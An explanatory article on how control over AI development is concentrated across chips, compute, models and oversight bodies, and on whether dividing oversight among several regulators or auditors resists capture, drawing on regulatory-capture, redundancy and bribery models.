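# Concentration of control over AI development, and whether a fragmented field resists capture

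## What control over AI means, and how capture and fragmentation are defined

Concentration of control over artificial intelligence (AI) is the degree to which a few companies, governments or individuals decide which AI systems get built, who can use them and what rules their makers must follow. A handful of companies train the most capable models, and fewer still make the chips those models run on. Many proposals for governing AI are based on the assumption that a field with many developers, auditors, standards bodies and regulators is harder for one party to control for its own purposes. Most of the vocabulary comes from economists and political scientists, who were debating how firms influence their regulators long before AI companies existed.

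### The control points

A control point is a resource or decision that others need before they can build, release or approve an AI system. The eight that matter here are listed roughly in the order they arise as a system is developed.

The first control point is the supply of chips. Companies such as Nvidia design the specialised processors, and a very small number of factories, chiefly those of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, can make them. A supplier with more orders than it can fill decides who gets chips first, and a government with authority over that supplier can forbid sales to a whole country. The second control point is ownership of compute, the computing capacity (mostly chips in data centres) that developers use to train and run AI. Much of it belongs to the hyperscalers, the very large data-centre owners Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. An owner can set the rent, favour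 its own AI division over a tenant, or decline to renew a lease. Use of compute is a separate control point, because a developer with a long lease can decide what runs on the machines, including which model to train, without owning any chips.

A trained model is a file of numbers called parameters. Whoever holds the only copy can sell access to it, withdraw that access, change the model's behaviour for every user at once, or keep the best version for internal use. A developer that releases an open-weight model lets anyone download and run the parameters, and gives up most of this power because it cannot recall the copies. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, explain why few parties hold the best models. Training costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs little, so the average cost falls as sales grow. Talent, data and compute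 are also scarce. They expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, with intense competition among the models behind them.

Distribution is the route by which a model reaches people, such as an operating system, a search engine, or an office suite. A company that owns both a model and the route can put its own product in front of every user and charge rivals for a place or shut them out. Vipra and Korinek worry about this vertical integration because it could extend a monopoly in models into the many markets that use them.

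The last three control points belong to overseers, meaning any body that checks developers or sets rules for them. A tester chooses which dangers to look for and what counts as a pass. The people who draft a technical standard, such as a written specification of how to measure a risk, can make it fit one company's habits. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that dominant technology companies deliberately promote standards that copy their internal practices because smaller or differently built competitors will struggle to comply.

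Law differs from other forms of control because it can override them. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, observed that the state has a power that even its mightiest citizens lack, the power to coerce. A company with most of the world's chips can raise a rival's costs, but only a state can forbid the rival to operate. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not allowed a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

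### A measure of concentration

Concentration, at any one of these points, is the degree to which a few parties hold most of it. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all parties:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Suppose four companies own all the compute in a country, with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. Squaring each share and adding the results gives an index of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Four equal owners would give 2,500, and a single owner would give the maximum of 10,000. The unequal four score higher than the equal four because squaring gives large holders extra weight. According to the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), American competition authorities generally consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above 1,800.

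If the owners with 40 and 20 percent merge, the index rises by twice the product of their shares, or 1,600 points, to 4,600. In a highly concentrated market, the authorities presume that a merger adding more than 100 points is likely to enhance market power. If the larger company instead quietly dictates the smaller one's decisions without a merger, an analyst working from the list of registered owners will still report 3,000. The index also depends on where the boundary of the market is drawn. A developer that rents all its machines has no share in an index of ownership but may have a very large share in an index of use.

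### What counts as capture

Stigler's thesis was that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". This idea of "regulatory capture" is now attributed to him, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that his article never used the phrase. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, control over the entry of rivals, measures that hold back substitutes or promote complementary products, and price-fixing. Cash is less attractive because a subsidy draws in newcomers who then share it, which was how Stigler explained why American oil refiners wanted import quotas. A licence to train large AI models would be the same type of benefit if only the present leaders could afford to qualify for it.

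*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviewed the research that followed and gave two definitions of capture, both of which Dickinson quotes. The broad definition is any process through which special interests affect what the state does. The narrow one is the process by which a regulated monopoly comes to manipulate the agency meant to control it. The broad definition includes even an ordinary letter from a trade association to a minister, so it is too broad for anyone who uses "capture" to describe a failing.

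Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use a stricter definition, under which regulation is captured only if the industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly or consistently moves it away from the public interest and towards the industry's. Anyone alleging capture therefore has to say what the public interest required, in terms that evidence could refute, then show that policy moved away from it, and then show that the industry acted on purpose and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Allegations very often skip the final step. Every regulation benefits somebody, so the existence of beneficiaries does not establish capture, though Stigler himself recommended deducing a law's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss accept that their definition may lead them to miss real cases, but consider false alarms the more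 common error.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak when the public still gains from the regulation on balance, and strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new agency. Some captors want more rules, as Stigler's refiners did, while others want fewer, such as a developer that wants a safety test dropped. Carpenter and Moss call influence that weakens regulation "corrosive capture".

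For AI, the definition of capture has to cover more than regulators, because auditors and frontier developers are also worth capturing. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability available at the time. In this wider sense, an overseer or developer is captured when it serves the ends of one party instead of the purposes for which its founders created it. OpenAI's structure in 2023, as Vipra and Korinek describe it, included a safeguard against capture by investors. A non-profit owned most of the company, only a minority of the non-profit's board could hold financial stakes in the business, and the members without stakes made the important decisions.

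### Payment, expertise and outlook

Inducements can include campaign contributions and the hope of a later job with the company, as well as bribes. Carpenter and Moss distinguish these from threats, where an agency would like to act but the firm deters it with the prospect of a lawsuit or a political fight. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on private regulators for AI, adds that where the prize for being first to market is large, a company's rewards to a regulator may outweigh any incentive a government could offer.

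Regulators can come to depend on a firm's expertise without any reward from the firm. According to Dickinson, agencies struggle to recruit people who understand current systems, and even a well-staffed agency does not know how users behave or how a firm tunes its model after release. Officials who recognize these gaps ask the firms, which have a strong incentive to frame the problem in a way that suits them. In a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel attributes the shortage of specialists to higher pay in the private sector. Dickinson sees these problems as a reason to avoid AI-specific laws, but they could equally be a reason to pay regulators more.

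Shared outlook is the hardest of the three to detect. After years of contact with an industry, officials may come to think as its managers do and struggle to imagine another approach, perhaps without noticing. The legal scholar James Kwak named this cultural capture. *Both eyes open* gives a reason to expect it in AI: the people qualified to regulate the industry are often qualified to work in it, and they may settle into the same views about which risks are real. Carpenter and Moss would still ask for proof that firms deliberately cultivated those views. But an agency full of former AI researchers could share the companies' blind spots without anyone having arranged it. Under the strict definition, that agency would not count as captured, though the public would be no better protected than if it did.

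A company can persuade a regulator without capturing it. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?*, call industry participation an important part of policymaking but warn that it can lead to capture. If a company gives a regulator sound data that the regulator can check and is free to reject, it has persuaded the regulator honestly, even if the resulting rule suits the company. Its influence becomes a problem when the regulator cannot check the data or would suffer for rejecting it.

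*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of capture through information in the sources cited by 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. If companies were swamping agencies with technical material, business comments should have contained more of it. Instead, they contained less evidence than other comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of capture through information. The study does not cover private meetings, and it measures what commenters supplied, not whether it changed officials' minds.

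### Who might do the capturing

The obvious captor is a single company, but a coalition of companies can also be one, and its members need not be large. Under the oil import quotas that Stigler studied, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent, because small firms had more influence in politics than in the market. An industry of many firms can capture its regulator if the firms want the same thing.

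Governments can be captors too. A ruling party might press a standards committee to approve a favoured supplier, or make a developer's contracts depend on how its model answers political questions. Carpenter and Moss accept that labour unions or activists could distort a regulation, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that the regulated industry is far from the only problem facing a central AI regulator. The captor may also be a small group inside a company or a government, in which case market shares do not change. Examples include a few executives who can alter a model without telling the board, or a few officials who run an agency for their own ends.

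### Fragmentation, and two ways to divide approval

Fragmentation is the division of a function among several formally separate organisations. Formally separate organisations can still depend on the same things. Two auditors may rely on grants from the same donor, run the same test software and recruit from the same laboratory. A common cause, meaning one event or shared dependence that compromises several organisations at once, can then disable both. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek listed the large technology companies that had invested in five leading AI companies. Salesforce had invested in three of the five (Anthropic, Hugging Face and Cohere), and so had Nvidia (Inflection AI, Hugging Face and Cohere). A minority stake falls well short of control, and companies with a shareholder in common may compete hard. Still, counting five companies does not measure these ties, and how much protection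 the ties remove depends on how likely they are to compromise several companies at once.

The effect of adding overseers also depends on whose approval a firm needs. Under joint approval, it must satisfy every overseer. A restaurant that needs approval from both a fire inspector and a food inspector gains nothing by corrupting one if the other refuses. Under free choice of overseer, the firm needs only one approval and chooses who gives it. In Britain, older cars must be tested every year, but any licensed garage can do the test. One lax garage is enough to serve every driver with bad brakes who is willing to travel to it, however strict the others are.

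So adding an overseer makes approval harder to get if all overseers must agree, but easier if the developer can choose among them. Carpenter and Moss mention banks that chose their markets or legal form to fall under the least rigorous regulator. This is forum shopping, seeking out the body most likely to give the wanted answer, and a developer that can hire any outside evaluator it likes can do the same. Joint approval also has a weakness, since it gives each overseer a veto. A party must win over every overseer to get a dangerous model approved, but only one to block a competitor's safe model.

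### Description and cause

Control can be more concentrated at some of the eight points than at others, for example very concentrated in chip manufacture and much less so in models behind the frontier. Shares of control describe this concentration, but they can't by themselves show whether dividing control prevents capture, which is a causal question. Vipra and Korinek thought that concentration among AI developers might increase regulatory capture, but also that a dominant developer might take more account of safety risks because it would be under less pressure to rush. *Both eyes open* argues that many private regulators with overlapping duties would be more likely to avoid capture than a public regulator, but acknowledges that its model does not include capture. The claim also depends on what "overlapping" means. If a company must satisfy several of those regulators, each adds a check,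 but if it may choose among them, it can leave one for another.

Testing such a claim requires comparing otherwise similar firms under divided and undivided oversight, and such comparisons are hard to find. Legislatures may divide oversight where they already fear capture, so divided systems could show more capture than undivided ones even if the division had reduced it.

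## Redundancy and dependence among organisations

Few studies directly compare divided and undivided oversight, but since the 1960s researchers in public administration have studied the more general question of whether several fallible organisations doing the same job are more reliable than one. In theory they are far more reliable, provided that they fail independently. Real organisations often don't fail independently, because they share funders, staff and habits of thought.

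### Landau's case for overlap

The political scientist Martin Landau (1969) began *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* with an airliner whose rudder malfunctioned in flight. The pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft and landed. Landau explained that a commercial airliner is very redundant, with more ways of doing each vital job than it ordinarily needs. Administrative reformers, by contrast, regarded overlap in government as waste and wanted no two agencies to have the same task.

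Landau took his mathematics from John von Neumann, who had shown that adding enough spares can make a system of unreliable parts as reliable as desired. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on Acquisition Talk, a blog about American military procurement, quotes Landau stressing that this takes few spares, since reliability grows geometrically while the number of parts grows only arithmetically. Farnam Street, a website on decision-making, quotes an example from Jonathan Bendor's book *Parallel Systems*. If each brake circuit in a car fails one time in ten, and the circuits fail independently, two fail together one time in 100 and three one time in 1,000.

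He also thought organisations needed overlap to find errors. An organisation with the fewest possible parts has nothing to compare its results with, so it can go on making a mistake without noticing. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) applies this to the F-35 fighter, a single programme with no rival design to compare it with. It also gives the example of rocket launches, for which the Pentagon was paying over $400 million each on average. Nobody could show that this was too much until SpaceX offered a launch for under $100 million.

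Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, described how stripping out spare capacity can leave an organisation vulnerable to disruption. Soon after Chrysler installed an assembly line that needed no stock of parts, a strike idled 21,000 workers at plants where nobody had walked out, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. Landau and Chisholm wanted independent experts to look for the failures that could destroy a whole programme, and managers to add redundancy only at those points, as Boeing did when it put three inertial navigation systems in the 747.

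### The arithmetic of five overseers

Suppose that five overseers check an AI developer, and that one party, the captor, has a 20 percent chance of capturing each of them. If the captures are independent, the chance that the captor holds exactly k of the five is

P(k) = C(5, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁵⁻ᵏ

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to pick k overseers out of five. The chance of holding all five is 0.2⁵, or 0.032 percent. The chance of holding a majority is the sum for three, four and five overseers, 5.12 + 0.64 + 0.03, or 5.8 percent. The chance of holding at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent.

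The relevant figure depends on the approval rule and on whether the captor wants permission for its own dangerous model or wants to block a competitor's safe one. Overseers not controlled by the captor are assumed to refuse dangerous models and approve safe ones. The last column of the table adds a common cause.

| Approval rule | The captor wants | Overseers it must hold | Chance if captures are independent | Chance with a 10% common cause |
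|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single overseer | Permission or a block | The only one | 20% | 20% |
| Joint approval | Permission | All five | 0.032% | 10.0% |
| Joint approval | A block | Any one | 67% | 50% |
| Majority vote | Permission or a block | Any three | 5.8% | 11% |
| Free choice of overseer | Permission | Any one | 67% | 50% |
| Free choice of overseer | A block | All five | 0.032% | 10.0% |

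Under joint approval by five organisations, if captures are independent, a captor gets a dangerous model approved about once in 3,000 attempts, compared with once in five under a single overseer. Under free choice of overseer, the captor succeeds two times in three, so five organisations protect the public less well than one would. Under a majority vote, the captor's chance of success is between those two figures, and this is the only one of the three rules that gives both kinds of captor the same chance.

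Joint approval is a poor defence against a captor who wants to block. A competitor's safe model gets through only if all five overseers are free of the captor, which happens 33 percent of the time. The same arithmetic applies to Acquisition Talk's production line, where a process with 100 steps, each 99 percent reliable, succeeds only 36.6 percent of the time. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's theory into a theory of organisational reliability that counts both types of error, which for an overseer are letting through something dangerous and stopping something safe. Extra vetoes make a wrong approval less likely and a wrong refusal more likely, so nobody can call a structure reliable without saying which error would do more harm.

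Now add a common cause. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that one event, such as a takeover of the foundation that funds all five overseers, delivers all of them to the captor. To keep each overseer's total chance of capture at 20 percent, its separate chance when the event does not happen must fall to one in nine, because 0.10 + 0.90 × 1/9 = 0.20. The chance that the captor holds all five is then

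0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)⁵ ≈ 0.10002

or about 10 percent, more than 300 times the independent figure. Each overseer is exactly as likely to be captured as before. An investigator who examined them one at a time would find no difference between the two fields.

The NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* states that no amount of redundancy can bring a system's chance of failure below the chance of a common cause. In the example, with the common cause at 10 percent, adding a second overseer under joint approval would nearly halve the captor's chance, from 20 percent to 11.1 percent, but three more overseers would lower it by only about one more point. Reducing the common cause to 1 percent would bring the captor's chance down to about 1 percent. So after the second overseer, money spent on removing shared dependence would reduce the risk much more than money spent on further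 overseers.

The common cause has the opposite effect where capturing one overseer is enough. The chance that the captor holds at least one falls from 67 percent to 50 percent, because captures now tend to happen together and so it is more common for no overseer to be captured. Shared dependence therefore does the most harm under joint approval, which is also the rule that benefits most from independence.

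### How added safeguards backfire

The engineering paper *Redundancy Killers* describes two ways failures become linked. One failure can cause another, as when an overseer copies a captured colleague's verdict without repeating the tests. Or an outside event can cause both, as the takeover of the foundation did.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials hurried to add guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. Norman (2004) summarised Sagan's three reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less*. The first is common-mode error, in which the parts of a system share a weakness or an added part disables the rest. The DC-10 airliner, for example, had three hydraulic systems, each with its own pumps and fluid, and aviation experts considered the loss of all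 three impossible until one engine broke apart and disabled them all. An extra guard can cause this kind of error because he knows the site and his colleagues trust him. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, cite a database in which guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities.

Sagan's second reason is social shirking, where each guard relaxes because others are on duty. An auditor who knows that four others will check the same model may skip the tedious tests. The third is overcompensation, where people who feel safer take more risks. A government that has hired five auditors may allow developers to build something it would have forbidden if it had hired only one.

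In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated common-mode error, shirking and overcompensation in a simple security system, adding guards one by one. He reports that common-mode error made the system less secure as it grew. Shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode error worse, but overcompensation did not cause added guards to reduce security. The simulation works out what follows from Sagan's assumptions, so it cannot show how strong the effects are at a real plant.

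The five overseers give a similar result for shirking. If they are independent and approval is joint, shirking would have to raise each one's chance of capture from 20 percent to more than 72 percent before the five did worse than a single overseer at 20 percent. A much smaller chance of betrayal by an insider is enough to make the five worse. Suppose each overseer has a 5 percent chance of giving the captor something that defeats all the others' checks, such as the questions in a shared secret test. The chance that at least one of the five does so is 23 percent, which is higher than the single overseer's 20 percent chance of capture. Adding overseers can therefore make capture more likely when each one can undermine the rest, so it matters a great deal what they share with one another.

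In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, a reply to Sagan's article, Bunn added that guards in an enlarged force may stop feeling valued, and cited interviews suggesting that this had happened at some American plants. But he held that all these arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that adding guards has no substantial benefit. A larger group also allows a two-person rule, under which nobody enters a sensitive area alone. An AI evaluator could copy that rule by having staff from two organisations present at each test, which would make betrayal harder.

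### Dependence on the same resources

An overseer needs money, staff and access to the systems it checks, and whoever supplies these gains some power over it. Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, built resource dependence theory on this observation. They adopted the sociologist Richard Emerson's view that A has power over B to the degree that A controls something B values and cannot get elsewhere. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) lists money or physical goods, information, and social legitimacy as the resources the theory treats as most relevant. Legitimacy matters mainly when the party that confers it also controls money, goods or information.

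Two organisations can hold this kind of power over each other. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) gives the example of General Motors, which depended on Fisher Body for car bodies it could not buy in volume elsewhere, while Fisher Body depended on General Motors as its main customer. An evaluator that needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model depends on the developer. The developer depends on the evaluator only if it needs approval from that particular evaluator. Joint approval creates this second dependence, and letting the developer choose its overseer removes it. The approval rule therefore affects the chance of capture itself, which the arithmetic above held fixed at 20 percent for every rule.

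Pfeffer and Salancik also described the tactics organisations use to manage dependence, which Davis and Cobb rank from least to most constraining: keeping alternative suppliers, joining an association, forming an alliance, giving the other party a board seat, and merging with it. An organisation that gives another party a board seat gives up some sovereignty in return for support. If an auditor short of funds gives a seat to its largest client, it makes that client's influence permanent. If three auditors give seats to the same client, the captor has three fewer organisations to win over.

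Dependence on several parties can protect an overseer when those parties want different things. Wry and colleagues consider the theory's most distinctive insight, and the one later researchers most neglected, to be that an organisation is surrounded by other organisations with conflicting demands and cannot satisfy them all. An auditor with ten clients of equal size can risk offending one, but five auditors that all depend on the same client for their income cannot risk offending it. The number of separate sources of money and access is therefore a better measure of auditors' independence than the number of auditors.

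The evidence for resource dependence theory is broad but uneven. Wry and colleagues examined every study in 29 leading journals that cited Pfeffer and Salancik's book between 1978 and 2011. The vast majority mentioned it only in passing, but where researchers derived hypotheses from it, such as about mergers or shared directors, the results mostly supported them. Davis and Cobb point out that the original analyses compared whole industries, and a pattern among industries may not hold among firms. Pfeffer and Salancik reported that competitors shared directors more often in concentrated industries, even though American law had banned competitors from sharing directors since 1914. They probably found this because their industry categories were too broad, with one grouping together makers of paint, perfume and medicines. The theory is a good guide to where an overseer is vulnerable, but it does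 not quantify that vulnerability.

### Imitation and shared training

Organisations with no funder in common can still come to resemble each other. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) found that managers in the same field make their organisations more alike even as they rationally try to change them, and described three pressures that produce this similarity.

Coercive pressure comes from the state and from other organisations that an organisation depends on. If one government buys most AI audits and prescribes a form for the report, every auditor will organise its work around that form. Mimetic pressure is the pull to copy others when goals are unclear or the technology is poorly understood. If a new evaluator is unsure how to measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon, it will probably start from an established evaluator's test. Normative pressure comes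 from the professions, whose members take the same courses, read the same journals and move between employers.

These pressures can make overseers alike even if no one is trying to capture them. Common methods let the public compare results, but they also mean that a misleading test result that satisfies one overseer will probably satisfy the others. DiMaggio and Powell expected these pressures to vary with how centralised an organisation's resources are, how uncertain its technology is and how professional its field has become. On that account, overseers are likely to converge in a young field with few funders and unsettled science.

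People who work separately still make some of the same mistakes. The engineer Jack Ganssle recounts an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers each write a program to the same specification, then ran a million automated tests on every version. Many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs, and the researchers rejected the assumption of independent errors at the 99 percent confidence level. A common source of error was a weak understanding of how computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had set. The result still counts against the idea that separate teams are enough for independence, because several teams can fail at the same point in a hard problem without any contact.

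### Ostrom's case for many centres

Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, made the best-supported argument for dividing authority. Her prize lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), cites large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world as evidence against the presumption that governments always protect shared resources better than the people who use them. It also cites laboratory games in which players drew on a shared resource. Game theory predicted that talk without binding promises would change nothing, but players who could talk to each other took less and earned more in total.

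Elinor Ostrom's interest in the subject began in California, where she studied a large group of private and public water producers who shared a groundwater basin. Vincent Ostrom and Charles Tiebout were then working out the idea of a polycentric system, which has many formally independent centres of decision. Their definition left open whether the centres also behave independently, which had to be found out case by case, so Elinor Ostrom never claimed that having many centres is enough.

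The arrangements that lasted shared several conditions. Users knew who had a right to the resource, and most of them could take part in changing the rules. Monitors were users or answered to them. Penalties started small and rose with repeated offences, and people had a cheap way to settle disputes. Higher authorities recognised the users' right to organise, and in large systems small bodies were part of larger ones.

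AI oversight meets few of these conditions at present. The people a dangerous model might harm do not usually choose its auditors, and an auditor that passes such a model may lose little. The irrigation studies also measured how well a resource was looked after, not how well a group of overseers resists one determined captor. Communication could even help the captor, because talk that helps farmers limit their water use could also help overseers agree to be lenient with a developer.

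Still, Ostrom and Landau point out that overseers working side by side can notice and correct each other's failures over time. The capture arithmetic leaves out this benefit because it describes a single moment. In the example with the common cause, if the captor holds any of the five overseers, there is an 80 percent chance that at least one other is uncaptured. If a field has only one overseer and it is captured, nobody is left to object. An uncaptured overseer can refuse under joint approval, but under free choice it can only publish what it knows, which helps if someone with authority over the captured overseer is willing to act on it.

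### The unknown size of the common cause

The 20 percent and the 10 percent in the example are invented, and theory cannot supply real values. Dividing a function may also change the chance of capturing each part. If one regulator's budget were split among five small agencies, and each had a 40 percent chance of capture instead of 20, a captor would control all five about 1 percent of the time and at least one about 92 percent of the time, even if the agencies were fully independent. Researchers can use models of bribery to calculate what a captor would have to pay, and laboratory experiments to test whether groups of people fail independently. Neither method can show how often actual AI overseers fail together.

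Engineers face the same difficulty with machines, where the data are much better. *The impact of diversity upon common cause failures* describes a system with three components. If the components failed independently, designers could meet the system's reliability target with components that each fail 1.8 percent of the time. With a realistic level of failures from shared causes, they would need components that each fail less than 0.5 percent of the time. The paper concludes that an accurate estimate of the system's reliability requires an accurate estimate of how dependent the components are.

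The yearly chance of a common cause is harder to estimate for AI oversight than for pumps, which engineers can run by the thousand until they break. AI oversight has only a handful of organisations and a short history, and captors have every reason to hide what they have done. If the common cause had a 10 percent chance of striking each year, ten years would still pass without an event 35 percent of the time. If the yearly chance were 1 percent, that would happen 90 percent of the time. A clean decade is therefore only weak evidence for the lower figure, although under joint approval the captor's chance of success would differ about tenfold between the two.

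## Economic models of capture with several overseers

The capture arithmetic took each overseer's chance of capture as given. Economists have built models in which that chance depends on incentives. A firm offers a bribe, in cash or any other form, and the overseer weighs it against the reward for honesty. The government anticipates the bribe when it sets that reward. In some of these models, several overseers are harder to bribe than one, while in others they create new problems. The results differ mostly because the models use different assumptions about how firms and overseers bargain.

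### An inspector before the accident, an investigator after it

Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, ask whether the body that inspects a risky firm should also investigate its accidents. In their model, the firm can take costly precautions that make an accident less likely, but outsiders can't see whether it has. After an accident, the firm has no assets left to seize, so a fine would be useless. The government instead promises a reward if no accident happens. The reward could be money, lighter regulation in future or a better reputation. The firm also has hidden funds that it can spend on bribes.

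Suppose that precautions cost the firm 3.9 and raise its chance of avoiding an accident from 50 to 90 percent. An inspector has a 50 percent chance of discovering, before any accident, that the firm has skipped them, and the firm then forfeits the reward. The smallest reward that makes precautions worthwhile is

reward = cost of precautions ÷ (gain in safety + chance of escaping an accident without precautions × chance of detection)

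or 3.9 ÷ (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 6. At that level a careful firm expects 0.9 × 6 − 3.9 = 1.5, and a careless one expects 0.5 × 0.5 × 6 = 1.5. Without the inspector the government would have to offer 9.75.

An inspector who catches the firm can report it or take a bribe to stay silent. His silence is worth 3 to the firm because it still has an even chance of avoiding an accident and collecting the 6. The government can prevent the bribe by paying the inspector at least as much for a report as he could get from the firm. Anything that makes the firm's money worth less to him therefore reduces the amount the government has to pay.

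Hiriart and colleagues assume that the cost of hiding a bribe rises more than proportionally with its size. A large payment is more likely to attract attention, and managers find it harder to take a large sum out of a company's budget unnoticed. Suppose that hiding a bribe costs 0.1 times the square of its size. A single bribe of 10 then costs 10 to hide, which leaves nothing for the overseer. Two bribes of 5 cost 2.5 each to hide, so the overseer receives half the money. A firm can therefore capture an overseer more cheaply if it can pay them on two occasions instead of one.

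The model has three possible outcomes: no accident, an accident that the investigation fails to explain, and an accident after which the investigation uncovers the missing precautions. If one body both inspects and investigates, the firm can promise it a bribe in all three, because the body will keep quiet about whatever it finds. If a separate investigator uncovers the missing precautions, they will also discover the bribe, and the inspector will lose the money. The firm can then usefully promise the inspector a bribe only in the other two outcomes.

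If the investigator succeeds after half of all accidents, the three cases have chances of 50, 25 and 25 percent for a careless firm. The firm can pay a single body 3 in every case. Hiding the payment costs 0.9 of that, so the body keeps 2.1. With a separate investigator, the firm can pay the inspector only 75 percent of the time. To spend the same 3 on average, it must promise him 4, of which hiding costs 1.6. He keeps 2.4 three times in four, or 1.8 on average. Separation therefore lets the government secure an honest report for 1.8 instead of 2.1. Hiriart and colleagues prove that it helps in this way however often the two overseers look into the firm.

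The result disappears if the cost of hiding rises only in proportion to the bribe. If hiding used up 30 percent of any payment, the inspector would keep 2.1 under either arrangement. A fixed cost would reverse the result. If every bribe cost 0.9 to hide, separation would raise the inspector's average takings from 2.1 to 2.3, because the firm would have to hide a payment less often. Some inducements may be closer to the fixed-cost case than to the one in the model. For example, a promise of a senior job to an official may be no harder to hide than a promise of a junior one.

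Separation also does little where accidents are rare. If a careless firm avoided an accident 99 percent of the time, even a perfect investigator could disrupt its plans only 1 percent of the time, and the firm would have to raise its promised bribe by only about 1 percent. AI overseers who worry mainly about rare disasters would gain almost nothing from separation unless investigators also examined near misses.

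Hiriart and colleagues also make two assumptions about the overseers. They initially assume that each expects the other to stay honest. When they let the firm plan to bribe the investigator too, the government has to pay him as well, and in their example separation is still better if the inspector is likely enough to catch the firm. They assume throughout that the two overseers don't collude, arguing that collusion would be too costly or too easy to detect. That may not be true of two overseers with the same funder.

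In the model, an investigator is useful only because he might expose a corrupt inspector. He arrives when there is nothing left to take from the firm, so he would add nothing if neither overseer could be bribed. A second agency costs money to set up, and the paper predicts that it will be worthwhile where inspections are cheap and routine, as in transport, or where a firm needs strong incentives to be careful, as in nuclear power. One of its examples is Canada, where the Department of Transport both set aviation safety rules and investigated accidents until doubts about its independence led the government to create a separate safety board. The US Department of Energy instead merged the enforcement work of two offices, a decision the paper's results call into question. Neither case tests the model, because the paper does not measure capture before and after either change.

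### Overseers who each know a part

Separation can also work by dividing what overseers know. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) split a regulator's tasks and information among several regulators, without assuming that any of them is honest. According to Hiriart and colleagues, each regulator then has only part of the information when it bargains with the firm, which makes side deals less efficient.

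A simplified example shows how ignorance lowers the bribe an overseer can demand. A developer is hiding a dangerous flaw in its model and the cost of repairing it. One overseer has found the flaw, and another knows the repair cost. The first overseer's silence is worth 10 to the developer if the repair is expensive and 4 if it is cheap, and the two are equally likely. An overseer who knew everything would charge 10 or 4 accordingly, for an average of 7. One who knows only about the flaw, and wants to be certain of a deal, can ask for no more than 4. Dividing the information between overseers therefore reduces the bribe a government must outbid from an average of 7 to 4.

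Laffont and Martimort assume that regulators make only offers the firm will accept whatever its hidden characteristics. Under that assumption, their result still holds if the firm's preferences or the order of events change. It does not cover an overseer who risks a refusal. In the example, he could ask for 10, be refused half the time and collect 5 on average, which is less than the 7 an overseer who knew everything would collect.

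The overseers also have to keep their information separate. AI evaluators who pool their findings will recognise dangers sooner, but they will also learn how much their silence is worth to the developer. Hiriart and colleagues mention a model by Kofman and Lawarée that depends on the opposite arrangement, in which competing agencies have overlapping information and a government can check one agency's report against another's. The more information two overseers share, the better a government can compare their reports, but the more each overseer knows about the value of its silence.

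### Officials who each ask for payment

So far, the firm has offered a bribe to escape a rule. Officials can also demand bribes from firms that deserve approval. *Corruption* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1993) models several officials who have power over the same firm, each setting his own bribe without consulting the others.

Suppose that the value of a permit to different firms is spread evenly between 0 and 100. One corrupt official who controls the permit will make the most money by charging 50, which half the firms will pay. If a firm needs two officials' signatures, each official sets his price without counting the money his colleague loses when a higher price drives firms away. Each will charge 33, so the total price is 67 and only a third of the firms pay. With five officials, the total reaches 83 and only one firm in six pays.

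| Officials whose approval a firm needs | Each official's bribe | Total price of a permit | Share of firms that pay | Total taken from 100 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 2,500 |
| 2 | 33 | 67 | 33% | 2,222 |
| 5 | 17 | 83 | 17% | 1,389 |

The last column shows that the officials also take less in total than they would if one of them set the price for all, because they do not coordinate. Joint approval therefore raises the price of a permit but lowers the total amount paid.

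The higher price protects the public when a developer tries to buy approval for a dangerous model, but a developer with a safe model faces the same price. Only the firms that value the permit most will pay it. If those are the largest developers, corrupt joint approval will remove their smaller rivals and concentrate control over AI, even though no single party has captured the overseers.

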